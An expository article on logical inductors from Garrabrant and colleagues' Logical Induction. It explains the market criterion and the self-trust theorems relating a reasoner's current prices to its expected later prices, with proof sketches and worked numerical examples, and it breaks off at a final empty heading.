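# How logical inductors trust their own future beliefs, and how this compares with dynamic programming

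## What is a logical inductor?

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). They stated one condition that such probabilities should meet, built an algorithm that meets it, and showed that the condition implies many properties one would want in a reasoner with too little time to work everything out, including a form of trust in its own future beliefs.

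### Uncertainty about a fixed fact

The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but someone who has not calculated the digit might sensibly give that claim a probability of about 10%. They could resolve this uncertainty by thinking alone, without observing anything. Garrabrant and colleagues call it logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed before looking.

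Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the claim about the digit. If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and φ must be at least as probable as that sentence. If φ is false, it implies "1 + 1 = 3" and can be no more probable than that. The only permitted probabilities for φ are therefore 1 and 0, so the sensible 10% breaks the rules. In effect, probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience.

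An obvious fix is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. Several researchers have proposed versions of this, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is the only time anyone needs them.

A classic argument for probability theory has the same problem. It holds that a reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows the digit can do this to anyone who doesn't, so by this standard every reasoner who isn't omniscient is irrational. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents its criterion as a weaker version of the Dutch book standard, in which a reasoner needs protection only against betting strategies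 that a reasonably fast program could devise.

### The market

The vocabulary comes from the stock market, but the terms describe computations. Each sentence φ corresponds to a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, … the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price of φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is also the probability the reasoner assigns to φ that day, so P_n(φ) = 0.75 means 75%. These prices form a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in column by column. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count if given a row of forty ones.

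Proofs come from a *deductive process*, a slow theorem prover. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite, growing sets of sentences, D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 and so on. In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Once the process settles a sentence φ by proving or disproving it, a share in φ has a definite value. A good reasoner anticipates the process by assigning high prices to sentences that the process will prove much later and low prices to those it will refute.

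A *trader* is a rule for testing the prices. For each day n, it lists sentences and the number of shares to buy in each, where a negative number means a sale. These numbers may depend on the prices up to and including day n, and the trader buys and sells at day n's prices. One simple trader compares φ with its double negation ¬¬φ, which must have the same truth value. If φ is cheaper by δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of ¬¬φ.

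Traders face two restrictions. The first is that a trader must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the number of steps it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Polynomial time is mostly a convenient choice. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter limit would give cruder inductors that run faster, and a looser limit would give more refined inductors that run more slowly.

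The other restriction is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price produces only a small change in the order. Without this rule, some sentences could have no stable price. Standard techniques of mathematical logic allow a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader profits by buying χ at any price below 50 cents, because χ is then true, and by selling it at 50 cents or more, because χ is then false. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents therefore wants to trade at every price. If its orders must vary continuously, it neither buys nor sells at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells. The rule amounts to letting traders see prices only with finite precision.

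So a trader cannot use a sharp test such as "is the price above 0.7?", but it can use a *soft indicator*, a function that equals 0 up to the threshold, rises linearly to 1 over a short interval of width δ, and stays there. With a threshold of 0.7 and δ = 0.01, a price of 0.705 would score one half.

### The criterion

What remains is to say when a trader has beaten the market. It will not do to wait until every share has paid out, because some sentences never settle: Peano arithmetic, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes them. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the basic logical connectives ("and", "or", "not") and makes everything in D_n true. Write T_i for the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(…) for the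 value of a portfolio in world W. The trader's plausible net worth, over all days and all worlds, is then the set

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

A trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any market that satisfies the criterion.

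Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 100. On day 99, the trader's 99 shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its net worth could be as low as −$49.50. From day 100, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents times the number of days. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below −$49.50 and grows without limit.

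The lower bound excludes traders who profit only by taking on ever more risk. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. Each round makes money, but while holding the shares the trader could lose more than in any earlier round, so this does not count as exploitation.

A trader can profit even if its shares never pay out. Suppose the process will prove "φ or ψ" but can never prove φ or ψ separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, spending $5. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

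Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, even one designed with knowledge of how the market works. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all efficiently computable ones into a single large trader, with a budget for each member and smaller weights for those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain. To show that such prices exist, the proof uses a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices (subtracting for sales), then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At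 those prices, the combined trader buys a share only if it already costs $1 and sells one only if its price is already $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, and therefore at most $1 over all days. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader's gains would be unbounded, so none can.

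### Quantities, estimates and later days

Most results about logical inductors concern sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, one for each day. Such a sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Even then, almost all of the sentences may be infeasible to check. For example, φ_n could state that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could count to Ack(4, 4).

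The notation x_n ≈_n y_n means that x_n − y_n goes to zero as n grows. For instance, 0.1 + 1/n ≈_n 0.1. The one-sided version, x_n ≳_n y_n, means that x_n is at least y_n, up to an error that goes to zero.

Some questions have numerical answers, so the theory also uses *logically uncertain variables*. A logically uncertain variable is a quantity that mathematics fixes but whose value the reasoner may not yet know. Formally, it is a formula that provably holds for exactly one number. One example is the output of a slow program on input 7. Another is the number that equals 1 if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 if there are not, assuming the axioms settle which. For simplicity, the values lie between 0 and 1.

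The reasoner's estimate of such a variable X on day n is its *expectation*, E_n(X), which comes from the prices of n sentences about X:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [ P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n") ].

On day 4, for example, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might be 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and E_4(X) is their average, 0.6. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. The more familiar method, which splits the range into intervals and weights each by the probability that X falls in it, might give a total above 1. This is because early prices may not yet reflect that X has only one value, so several intervals could have high prices at once. If X is 1 when φ is true and 0 when φ is false, every sentence in the formula is equivalent to φ, and the expectation of X equals the price of φ in the limit.

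Finally, a *deferral function* f assigns each day n a later day f(n) > n. A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself, so that the calculation is feasible by the time day f(n) arrives. The functions n + 1 and 2n qualify, and so does 2ⁿ, which grows quickly but is easy to calculate.

### Patterns and limits

The criterion forces a market to pick up any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. Imagine a slow program that in fact outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Let φ_n state that its output on input n is one of the three. Each φ_n is provable, by running the program, but the deductive process may need until day 2ⁿ to get there. Garrabrant and colleagues show that P_n(φ_n) ≈_n 1 all the same: the price of the nth sentence is close to $1 by day n, long before the proof. Otherwise a trader could wait for a day on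 which the price sits below 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, buy a share, hold it until the proof comes in, and start again. It would make at least ε each time and never have more than $1 at stake. If such days kept recurring, its winnings would have no limit. (The real proof replaces the sharp threshold with a soft indicator.)

When no efficient method can find a better pattern in a sequence of statements, the market's prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π at positions Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows.

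These statements are about infinite sequences and hold in the limit, so they imply very little about a particular sentence on a particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money from one bad day. Similarly, the theory guarantees that the price of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" converges to 0 or 1, whichever is correct. It does not guarantee a price of 10 cents on the way there, and it gives no date by which the price must be right.

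The market is itself a computation, so arithmetic can express statements about its prices, including future ones. The price of φ_n on day 2n is a definite number that the reasoner may not yet know on day n, so it can be treated like any other logically uncertain variable. On day n, the market has a price for the sentence "on day 2n, φ_n will cost more than 70 cents", and the reasoner has an expectation of what φ_n will cost then. By day 2n the deductive process will have proved more theorems and the traders will have had longer to compute, which is a reason to expect the later price to be better. However, it will usually still be an estimate, made by the same reasoner and possibly long before any proof. Under the heading of self-trust, Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about how the current price of φ_n relates to its later price. These theorems bear on what such a reasoner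 should think today about what it will think tomorrow.

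## What do the self-trust theorems say?

The self-trust theorems relate a logical inductor's current prices to its expectations about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four about prices on the same day and four about prices on later days. All eight concern efficiently computable sequences and, like the results above, hold only in the limit.

In the formulas below, quotation marks around a price mean that the inductor is working with the program that computes the price, not the number itself. So E_n("P_n(φ_n)") is the inductor's estimate of what its own pricing program will output for φ_n.

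### Beliefs about current beliefs

Let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.6 and 0.8". Its truth depends on the output of a long computation, and the deductive process may need far more than n days to check it. The *Introspection* theorem guarantees that the inductor's price for ψ_n is still about right on day n. The theorem is a numerical version of the logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it.

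In general, take bounds a_n and b_n and a margin δ_n that shrinks to zero. Then there is an error ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if a_n + δ_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) ≤ a_n − δ_n or P_n(φ_n) ≥ b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

On a late day, ψ_n costs nearly $1 if φ_n costs 70 cents and almost nothing if φ_n costs 50 cents.

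The theorem holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a single day. It also doesn't constrain the price of ψ_n when the price of φ_n is very close to a bound. For example, if the margin is 0.001 and the price of φ_n is 0.6001, ψ_n could have any price.

That gap at the bounds matters because of sentences like the earlier χ, which refers to its own price. For any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, there is such a sentence χ_n for each day, true exactly if P_n(χ_n) < p. These are numerical relatives of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". The *Paradox Resistance* theorem gives their limiting price:

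P_n(χ_n) ≈_n p.

Suppose p is 0.8. Traders would profit without limit if the price were repeatedly well below or well above 80 cents, so it must converge to 80 cents. It eventually gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. A share is worth 80 cents only if it has an 80% chance of paying out, so to these traders the price must look about 80% likely to be slightly below 80 cents and 20% likely to be at or above it.

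Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking you how likely it is that, at 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true, so your probability would end up hovering around 80%.

The theorem applies only to the price of χ_n on day n. After that day, anyone can determine whether the sentence is true by computing P_n(χ_n) to enough decimal places, and its price then goes to 0 or 1.

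The other two same-day results, *Expectations of Probabilities* and *Iterated Expectations*, are about estimates:

P_n(φ_n) ≈_n E_n("P_n(φ_n)")

E_n(X_n) ≈_n E_n("E_n(X_n)")

If φ_n costs 37 cents, the inductor estimates its price at about 37 cents. Unlike Introspection, these results need no exception near a threshold, because a tiny error about a price changes an estimate of it only slightly, even when the error is enough to reverse the answer to "is it below 80 cents?" Neither result implies that 37 cents is a good price for φ_n.

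### Beliefs about later beliefs

The later-day results begin with *Expected Future Expectations*. For any deferral function f,

E_n(X_n) ≈_n E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)").

On day n, the inductor's estimate of X_n is about equal to what it expects to estimate on a later day f(n). For example, suppose X_n is the output of a program that is too slow to finish by day n. If n is large enough, the inductor cannot estimate the output at 0.3 on day n while expecting its estimate on day 2n to be 0.5 on average, because whatever makes it expect a higher estimate later has already raised its current one.

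Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for observations. If a detective thinks there is a 60% chance that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet guilty and a 40% chance that it will clear her, he should be 60% confident of her guilt today. A logical inductor, however, changes its estimates because of new proofs and longer computation, not because of observations.

For sentences, the same result goes by the name *No Expected Net Update*:

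P_n(φ_n) ≈_n E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)").

One consequence is that if an efficient program can already work out the later prices, today's prices approach them.

The theorem allows a price that is certain to move, as long as the expected later price is close to today's. Suppose φ_n is a claim about a digit of π, its price today is 10 cents, and the deductive process will settle it before day f(n). The inductor then gives a 10% chance to a later price near $1 and a 90% chance to a later price near zero, which average to about 10 cents.

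A reasoner can satisfy No Expected Net Update without trusting its future beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) give the example of a reasoner that assigns φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure that it will have worked out whether φ is true by day f(n). It is also sure that it will then assign φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its current one, so it satisfies No Expected Net Update even though it expects its later belief to be as wrong as possible.

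A stronger theorem rules this out. It is a weighted version of the previous results, called *No Expected Net Update under Conditionals*:

E_n("X_n · w_f(n)") ≈_n E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n)").

The weight w_f(n) is a number between 0 and 1. An efficient rule must calculate it from the prices up to day f(n), and it must vary continuously with those prices. If the weight is 1 when some later price is high and 0 when that price is low, the formula compares the two estimates only in cases where the price is high. Under the weighted theorem, the two estimates must match for every such weight, not just overall.

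The perverse reasoner fails this test. Let X_n be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weight be 1 when the later price is near $1 and 0 when it is near $0. On the left side, φ is true only when the later price is $0, so the product is always 0. On the right side, the later price and the weight are both 1 in half of the cases, so the expectation is 0.5. A logical inductor can't keep having expectations like these.

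Garrabrant and colleagues explain the weighted theorem by imagining that X_n is the value of a bundle of goods, with a weight that picks out the cases where the inductor will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents. Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives, roughly,

E_now(X | E_later(X) > 0.7) ≈ E_now(E_later(X) | E_later(X) > 0.7),

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the inductor assumes that it will value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its estimate of the bundle's value is the average of what it expects to think in those cases.

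This division is safe only if the expected weight doesn't shrink to zero. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 when divided by an expected weight of 0.5, but it becomes 1 when divided by an expected weight of 0.001. So the theorem guarantees nothing about what the inductor would believe given a later price that it considers less and less likely as n grows.

### Learning that a later belief will be high

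The last of the eight theorems is named *Self-Trust*. Its weight is a soft indicator, Ind_δ(x > p), which rises from 0 to 1 as the price x goes from p to p + δ.

Write α_n for the soft indicator that the later price of φ_n exceeds p_n, so that α_n = Ind_δ_n(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n). Write 1(φ_n) for the variable that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is

E_n("1(φ_n) · α_n") ≳_n p_n · E_n("α_n").

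Roughly, given that the inductor will later believe φ_n to a degree above p_n, its belief in φ_n now is at least about p_n.

This follows from the weighted theorem with α_n as the weight. The left side is approximately the expected value of the later price times α_n. Since α_n is positive only when the later price is above p_n, replacing the later price with p_n can only lower this expected value.

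For example, suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the width is 0.02. The inductor gives a 60% chance to a later price of 0.30, a 20% chance to 0.96 and a 20% chance to 0.98.

| Later price | Chance | Soft indicator | Chance × indicator | Chance × indicator × later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.3 | 0.292 |

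The left side of the theorem is 0.292 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so the inequality holds. Dividing 0.292 by 0.3 gives the inductor's current probability for φ_n given that its later price will be above 0.95, which is about 0.97. Without that condition, its current probability is much lower. By No Expected Net Update, it is the average of the possible later prices, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.568.

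The theorem concerns only what the inductor believes on the assumption that the later price is high. It doesn't imply that a high later price is likely, or that the current price is already high. A soft indicator for prices *below* a threshold gives the corresponding result for low prices. For example, given that the later price will be below 0.05, the current belief is at most about 0.05.

### Sentences about their own later price

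The rough statement of self-trust is not quite true if the inductor can condition on the exact later price. Let λ_n be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day f(n) is below 0.5. As with the earlier liar-type sentences, its price on day f(n) approaches 0.5. Its price on day n must match the expected later price, so the day-n price also approaches 0.5.

Now replace the soft indicator in the Self-Trust theorem with a sharp test:

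P_n("φ_n and P_f(n)(φ_n) ≥ p_n") ≳_n p_n · P_n("P_f(n)(φ_n) ≥ p_n").

The sharp version fails when the sentence is λ_n and the threshold is 0.5. The left side is the price of "λ_n is true and its later price is at least 0.5". That conjunction contradicts the definition of λ_n, so the deductive process can refute it for every n, and its price goes to zero. The right side is 0.5 times the price of "the later price is at least 0.5". This statement is the negation of λ_n and its price is about 0.5, so the right side is about 0.25. The sharp version would therefore require 0 to be at least 0.25.

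A good reasoner should violate the sharp version of self-trust here. Anyone who learns that the later price is exactly 0.5 can deduce that λ_n is false, and it would be a mistake to defer to the price instead. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call a sharp version "false and undesirable".

The soft version holds because it uses the later price only with limited precision. With a threshold of 0.49 and a width of 0.005, the soft indicator is 1 for any price above 0.495. For all large enough n, the later price of λ_n is above 0.495, so the left side is about equal to the current price of λ_n, which is about 0.5, and the right side is about 0.49.

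When the threshold is exactly 0.5, the left side is zero, because λ_n is true only when the soft indicator is 0. By the theorem, the right side must also tend to zero. The inductor therefore expects the later price to exceed 0.5 by at most a vanishing fraction of the width δ_n, even if δ_n shrinks, for example as 1/n.

The inductor assigns λ_n a probability close to zero given that λ_n will later cost exactly 50 cents, but a probability of about 0.5 given that it will later cost something extremely close to 50 cents.

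In this sense, a logical inductor can expect its later belief to be wrong. On day f(n), the price of λ_n will be about 0.5, but the true value of λ_n will be 1 or 0, depending on that price. Before then, the inductor can assign a high probability to the claim that the later price will be off by about 0.5. If it knew the exact price, it could also tell whether that price will be too high or too low. Without it, the two look equally likely, so the inductor has no reason to move its current price away from 0.5.

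### Agreement, deference and accuracy

It is easy to confuse three claims about a reasoner's later beliefs:

- its current belief equals the later belief it expects to have;
- its later belief deserves deference, in the sense that learning it should bring the current belief into line;
- its later belief is accurate.

No Expected Net Update proves the equality claim, but the example of the perverse reasoner shows that the equality can hold without any deference. The weighted theorem and Self-Trust show that a logical inductor does defer to its later prices, except where deferring would require their exact values, as with λ_n.

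Deference is closely related to *expected* accuracy. One of the goals that Garrabrant and colleagues set for a good reasoner is that it should expect its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its current ones. The weighted theorem makes this precise if accuracy means a low squared error, the square of the difference between the price and the truth value (1 or 0). Let the weight be the later price of φ_n itself. The theorem then implies that the expected squared error of the later price is approximately

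P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)²").

The expected squared error of the current price is P_n(φ_n) − P_n(φ_n)². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the later price's expected error is no larger, up to a difference that goes to zero. In the example with later prices of 0.30, 0.96 and 0.98, the expected error falls from about 0.245 to about 0.138. For λ_n it stays at about 0.25, because the inductor expects the later price to be no more informative than the current one.

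However, a reasoner can expect its later beliefs to be accurate when they are not. Suppose a reasoner prices every sentence in some sequence at 90 cents forever and knows that it will do so, but all the sentences are false. Its current belief equals its expected later belief. It also defers to its later belief, since on learning that the later price is 0.9 it would still say 0.9. It expects a squared error of 0.09 on each sentence, but the actual error is 0.81. If the deductive process refutes the sentences one by one, this reasoner is not a logical inductor, because a trader could profit without limit by selling shares in them. It is excluded because its prices don't respond to proofs, even though it trusts itself.

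Guarantees of accuracy therefore have to come from theorems that compare prices with the truth. One theorem is that the prices of provable sentences approach $1. Another, *Recurring Unbiasedness*, applies to sentences φ_i that the axioms can prove or disprove. It concerns the difference between the price of φ_i on day i and its truth value, averaged over the first n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often and that, if it converges, it converges to zero. The same is true of an average over only some of the sentences, as long as the rule for selecting them is efficient, depends continuously on the prices, and never stops selecting.

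This still allows long stretches of error. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if a certain hard-to-compute digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should price each sentence at about 50 cents. But each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so more than 90% of the sentences so far are true at the end of a true cluster, and fewer than 10% are true at the end of a false one. The average price matches the average truth value only at points in between.

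## Why must today's price match the expected later price?

If today's price of φ differs from its expected later price, a trader can profit without knowing whether φ is true. It buys one share, sells another, and reverses both trades on the later day.

### A trade that profits from the gap

The expected later price, E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)"), is the average price of n sentences, so a trader can buy it as a package with 1/n of a share in each. This package, a *later-price share*, pays an amount within 1/n of φ's price on day f(n). For example, if a trader buys one on day 10 and φ's later price is 0.37, four of the ten sentences are true and the package pays 0.40.

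Suppose φ costs $0.40 today and the later-price share costs $0.60. A trader can then do the following:

1. Today, it buys a share of φ for $0.40 and sells a later-price share for $0.60, which leaves it with $0.20.
2. On day f(n), φ costs some amount q. The trader sells its share of φ for q.
3. It also owes q on the later-price share that it sold, and pays this.

The trader keeps the 20 cents whether q is 0.05 or 0.95. It also doesn't matter whether φ is true, because the trader no longer holds any shares in φ.

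The trade also works in reverse, when φ costs $0.60 and the later-price share costs $0.40. The trader sells φ and buys the later-price share, which again leaves it with $0.20. On day f(n), it receives q for the later-price share and spends q to buy back φ.

The logical induction criterion counts these profits even if the deductive process has not settled φ, because in every plausible world each share the trader bought cancels one it sold, leaving only cash. Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to prove that the price of every sentence converges, even if the sentence is never settled. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60 forever, a trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, making 20 cents on every swing.

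### From the sketch to the proof

The sketch assumes that the later-price share is worth q on day f(n). The deductive process will eventually confirm this, because a sentence such as "φ costs more than 0.3 on day f(n)" describes the output of a program that halts. But confirming it could take far longer than f(n) days.

The trader doesn't have to wait, because the market can accurately estimate its own current prices. By the Expectations of Probabilities theorem, the market's estimate on day f(n) of φ's price that day is about q. A later-price share therefore costs about q on day f(n), and the trader can buy one back immediately.

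The proof of introspection still relies on settlement, but only of the later-price share, not of φ itself. Suppose the market's estimates of its own current prices were too low by 0.1 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy later-price shares on those days and wait for the deductive process to work out the true prices. The full proof uses two traders. Once the deductive process has ruled out every world in which a package of shares is worth less than some amount, the first trader can profit from any lower price by buying the package every day, so the price must eventually rise to that amount. The second trader buys such packages early and resells them after the rise, which forces the early prices up too.

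The published proof of No Expected Net Update starts from introspection on day f(n) and works backwards in three steps, without writing out the two-share trade.

1. **Match each sentence to its later day.** Define a new sequence in which the sentence for day f(n) is φ_n, and every day that is not f(n) for some n gets a contradiction. (For simplicity, assume that f never sends two days to the same later day.) An efficient program can produce this sequence because, by the definition of a deferral function, it can work out f(n) by the time that day arrives. Introspection then gives P_f(n)(φ_n) ≈_n E_f(n)("P_f(n)(φ_n)").
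2. **Describe the later day in a way that works on day n.** On day f(n), a sentence about the price can simply contain the number f(n). On day n, that number may be too long to write down. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) has about 2ⁿ binary digits, which no program can write in polynomial time. The proof therefore replaces the number with the program for f and its input n. Both descriptions provably refer to the same day, so the change makes a difference that goes to zero.
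3. **Carry the equality back to day n.** This step uses another result, the *Preemptive Learning* theorem.

Preemptive Learning applies to combinations of shares. Let A_n be one share of φ_n minus one later-price share, so that A_n costs 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 in the sketch. The theorem is

lim inf P_n(A_n) = lim inf sup_{m ≥ n} P_m(A_n).

Here "sup" is the highest price that A_n reaches on day n or later, and "lim inf" is the lowest level that a sequence keeps coming close to. Steps 1 and 2 show that A_n has a price of about 0 on day f(n), so for large n its highest price is at least about 0. By the theorem, its price on day n therefore cannot keep falling to −0.20. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the price cannot keep rising to 0.20. The price must therefore converge to 0, which is No Expected Net Update.

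A trader can profit in this way only if the price of the combination reliably recovers. The price of φ_n alone might not recover, since it could later go to $1 or $0. Subtracting the later-price share removes this uncertainty because both shares will cost about q on day f(n).

The proof of Expected Future Expectations follows the same steps for a logically uncertain variable, with one complication. An expectation on day m averages m prices, but a trader that bought its package on an earlier day n still holds only n sentences. A lemma shows that the m-sentence and n-sentence packages cost about the same for large n.

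### How the trader buys and sells

To prove Preemptive Learning, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that it fails and construct a trader that would then exploit the market. Suppose A_n keeps falling to −0.20 but always recovers to about 0 on some later day. The trader could use the following rules:

- start buying A_n when its price on day n is below −0.14, and buy a full unit at −0.18 or less;
- start selling when its price later rises above −0.06, and sell everything that is left at −0.02 or more.

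The trader earns at least 0.08 on each unit it buys and later sells. Unlike the trader in the sketch, which has to sell on day f(n), this one can sell on any later day when the price has recovered enough.

The trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so they grow gradually and a sale may take several days. If the soft indicator for selling is 0.25 one day, the trader sells a quarter of its unit. If the indicator is 0.5 the next day, it sells half of the remaining three quarters. It sells the rest once the price reaches −0.02. The trader records what it has sold so that it can calculate each new order efficiently.

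However, a trader can profit on every purchase and still not exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 on shares each day and resells them for $2, but the shares bought on day n don't sell until day 4n. By day n, the trader has spent n dollars but has sold only the shares from the first quarter of those days, for about n/2 dollars. It is therefore about n/2 dollars in debt, and its unsold shares might turn out to be worthless. Its possible losses grow without limit as n grows, so it does not exploit the market.

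The trader in the proof avoids this by limiting its open positions, meaning the trades whose profit it has not yet secured. Write α_i for the total number of shares that position i would buy and sell at full size, scaled so that it is at most 1. The trader takes position k at a fraction β_k of its full size, where

β_k = 1 − (the sum of β_i · α_i over all earlier positions that are still open).

For example, if the open positions already use 70% of the budget, the trader takes the next one at 30% of its full size. Since no share can gain or lose more than $1, the trader cannot lose more than $1 in total on the open positions.

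The trader counts a position as closed once it has checked that almost all of the position's trading is over and that the position shows a profit in every plausible world. After a complete resale, the second check is simple arithmetic, because no shares are left whose value could depend on the world. Every position eventually closes and frees its part of the budget, so if the mispricing continued forever, the trader could keep taking new positions. Its profits would then grow without limit while its losses never exceeded $1. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the mispricing must shrink toward zero.

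The trader can wait an extremely long time between trades. Suppose f(n) = 2ⁿ and the trader puts its whole budget into one position at a time. A position opened on day 10 may stay open until day 1,024, and one opened that day may stay open until day 2¹⁰²⁴. The trader still makes infinitely many trades, which is enough for a theorem about limits, but the argument gives no useful bound on how soon the market's prices improve.

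### Trades that depend on the later price

The same method proves the weighted theorem and Self-Trust. The trader doesn't know the weight on day n, because it depends on later prices, but can calculate it by day f(n). The proof of the weighted theorem takes the equality that introspection gives on day f(n) and multiplies both sides by the weight, which cannot make the error larger because the weight is at most 1. Preemptive Learning then carries the result back to day n.

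For Self-Trust, the weight is a soft indicator that the later price exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.70 and the width is 0.05, and consider two shares:

- an *indicator share*, which pays the value of the soft indicator;
- a *conditional share*, which pays the same amount if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

If the indicator share costs $0.40, Self-Trust requires the conditional share to cost at least about 0.70 × 0.40 = $0.28. Suppose it costs only $0.20. A trader buys one conditional share for $0.20 and sells 0.7 of an indicator share for $0.28, which leaves it with $0.08. It reverses both trades on day f(n):

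| Later price of φ | Soft indicator | Trader sells the conditional share for | Trader buys back 0.7 of an indicator share for | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.28 | 0.088 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

If the later price is 0.70 or less, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps its 8 cents. If the later price is higher, the trader can sell the conditional share for more than it needs to buy back the other share, so it keeps more than 8 cents.

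The opposite trade can lose money. If the conditional share costs $0.38, a trader can sell it and buy 0.7 of an indicator share, keeping $0.10. But if φ later costs $0.90, reversing the trades costs $0.20, so the trader loses $0.10 overall. This is why Self-Trust sets only a minimum price for the conditional share.

A sharp test would fail in this proof because the weight sets the number of shares to trade, and a sharp test would make that number jump.

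A conditional trade can also exploit the perverse reasoner described earlier, who is sure that its later price for φ will be $1 if φ is false and $0 if φ is true. The simple resale trade doesn't work here because today's price matches the expected later price. But the weighted theorem exposes a gap if the weight is 1 only when the later price is near $1. The trader buys a share that pays the weight if φ is true, for $0, and sells a share that pays the later price times the weight, for $0.50.

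If φ later costs $0, both shares are worthless. If φ later costs $1, the weight is 1, so the first share now pays $1 if φ is true, just as a share of φ does. As long as the market prices those two alike, the trader sells the first share for $1 and buys back the second for $1. The trader keeps its 50 cents in both cases. In the second case φ is false, but the trader has already sold the first share at the market's mistaken price of $1.

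### From a proof back to earlier prices

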